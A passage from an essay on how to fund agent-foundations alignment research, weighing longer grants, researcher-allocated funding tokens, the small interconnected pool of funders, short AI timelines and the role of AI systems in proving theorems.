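A different objection is that funders have already tried supporting unproven people with open-ended ideas. One researcher who benefited from such grants described the funders' choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide how often to try each of several slot machines. He argued that grantmakers had paid many newcomers to retrain or explore without producing any field-changing research. He considered this only a small reason to raise the bar, because everyone had expected the chance of success to be low.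 If each of 100 grants had a 1% chance of a field-changing result, there would be a 37% chance of none.

He had no count of the grants or their results, and others dispute that the grants were a fair test. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of $42,000 would support one person for perhaps a year. Disappointing results from short grants to beginners are weak evidence against longer support for people experts have come to know.

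### Proposals for longer support

One proposal from within the field would give new researchers at least two years of initial support and require few outputs. Funders would judge how a person's thinking develops over at least a year of light mentoring, instead of asking for a detailed research plan. They would value a convincing demonstration that an approach cannot work as highly as a new idea. Under these terms, Alice could have been paid to explain exactly why her problem was hard.

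The proposal would also shift decisions from grantmakers to experienced alignment researchers. Each researcher might receive five tokens, and each token would support one person for two years, with a possible extension. A token resembles a golden ticket, but it funds a person rather than a project. Tokens would help people whose work only a specialist can appreciate, but they would also concentrate power among researchers who may share blind spots or favour their friends. Newcomers encouraged to look for unorthodox ideas might also waste years on approaches that earlier researchers have already found inadequate.

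The Howard Hughes comparison gives some support for long, flexible grants. But those investigators had strong records and large budgets, and they still took four or five years to pull ahead. Two years may be long enough to see how a person thinks but too short to judge the results. Myers and Tham found that longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and few independent theorists have comparable job security.

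### What carries over from science funding

Scientists rejected by NIH can often apply to other funders with different reviewers. Agent foundations has fewer funders, and they are closely connected. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. He and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, are both taking part in Lightcone Commons, where some managers of the Long-Term Future Fund will evaluate projects. A researcher who applies to a second funder may therefore not get an independent judgement.

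The argument that a large funder can ignore risk is also weaker here, because it requires many projects that succeed or fail independently. Much of agent foundations assumes that a mathematical theory of idealised agents will apply to the AI systems that companies build. If that assumption is false, many projects will lose their value together. A funder can still include a few of these projects in a larger portfolio of AI safety research, where their failure would have little to do with the failure of, say, methods for monitoring language models.

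Funders of biomedicine can check their judgement, if imperfectly, against citations, patents and later grants. This is harder in agent foundations, because much of the work appears on internet forums, where citation counts mean little, and the people best able to say whether a result matters are often colleagues of those who produced it. With about seven grants a year, the field is also too small for a trial to show whether a funder's favourites did better than its rejects. Funders cannot easily correct for noise in their impressions either, because nobody knows the average quality of such proposals.

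Track records are a partial substitute, and Open Philanthropy required a strong one from applicants who wanted to study agency. In a field this young, this requirement may leave only a handful of eligible people, most of whom have worked with each other.

AI safety research may have less time to produce results than most of science. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in 2023, their median forecast was that AI would generally match humans within nine years. If a research programme needs ten years and has a 40% chance of getting that long before its results are needed, its expected value is 60% lower than it would be with unlimited time. A funder that marks it down for this reason is not being risk-averse. The advisers' 2016 warning about deep learning leading to transformative AI within 20 years also looks more relevant now that deep learning systems do much of the work of skilled programmers.

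Those systems also change the calculation because they can now do theoretical research. AI has proved mathematical results that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and software can check many such proofs. A theorist with a precise question about agents may therefore get an answer in days instead of years, which makes it cheaper to test an idea before asking for a large grant. Faster answers also weaken the objection that theoretical work will come too late.

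AI systems help most with proofs, which were already the easiest part of the field to referee. An AI system might prove that an algorithm meets the condition for logical induction, but somebody would still have to decide whether that condition captures good reasoning and matters for safety. AI systems could even make a grantmaker's job harder by producing many correct theorems about definitions of doubtful value. Some researchers want to keep a group of theorists at work so that they will be ready to direct AI systems toward the right questions. The opposite view is that capable AI systems will soon choose better questions themselves, which would make human work done now less valuable. But people would then have to trust an AI system's judgement about how to make AI safe, and they could not use a proof checker to test whether that judgement is sound.
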